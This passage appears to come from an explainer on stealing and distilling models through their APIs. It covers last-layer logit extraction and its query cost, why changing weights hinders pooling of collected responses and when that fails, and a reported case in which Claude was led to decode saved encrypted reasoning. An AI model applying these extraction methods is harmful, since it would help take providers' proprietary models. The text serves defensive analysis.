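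Old data doesn't suit every new method. The last-layer attack needs the logits of the same large set of tokens for every prompt. A company that had saved only five log-probabilities per reply during ordinary use couldn't run the attack on its archive. Someone who suspects a better method is coming has a reason to collect more data than current methods need.

Encrypted reasoning shows how quickly a stored output can gain value. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says Moonshot saved encrypted reasoning from Claude and later got Claude to turn it back into readable traces in new sessions. The encrypted blocks are useless without the provider's server, so the provider can prevent a collector from decoding saved blocks by refusing to accept old ones, an advantage it doesn't have with readable text.

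Changing the weights also hinders some collectors. Suppose an API returns logits, and the model's hidden state is a single number. Responses collected while W is (2, 1, 0) all lie on one line. If the provider then changes W to (2, 0, 1), new responses lie on a different line. Somebody who pooled the responses would find two independent directions and wrongly conclude that the hidden state has two numbers. In general, pooled responses from two models with h hidden numbers each can span up to 2h directions, so the collector has to analyse each model's responses separately.

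This protection fails if the provider retrains only the earlier layers and leaves W alone, because all the responses stay in the same slice and the collector can still pool them to recover W. A small change to W may be lost in the rounding errors. A change that exploits a symmetry, such as rotating the hidden states and adjusting W to match, leaves the outputs exactly as they were, so it doesn't interrupt collection. The provider also has to change W before the collector finishes. Carlini and colleagues needed fewer than 40 million queries to recover babbage's last layer, which would take about 11 hours at 1,000 queries per second.

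Model updates do little to hinder distillation. A student model can learn from both the old and new versions' answers, because a correct solution to a maths problem is a good training example whichever version wrote it. Updates do make it harder to copy the current model's exact behaviour, including its mistakes, so they hinder an attacker who wants fidelity more than one who wants accuracy.
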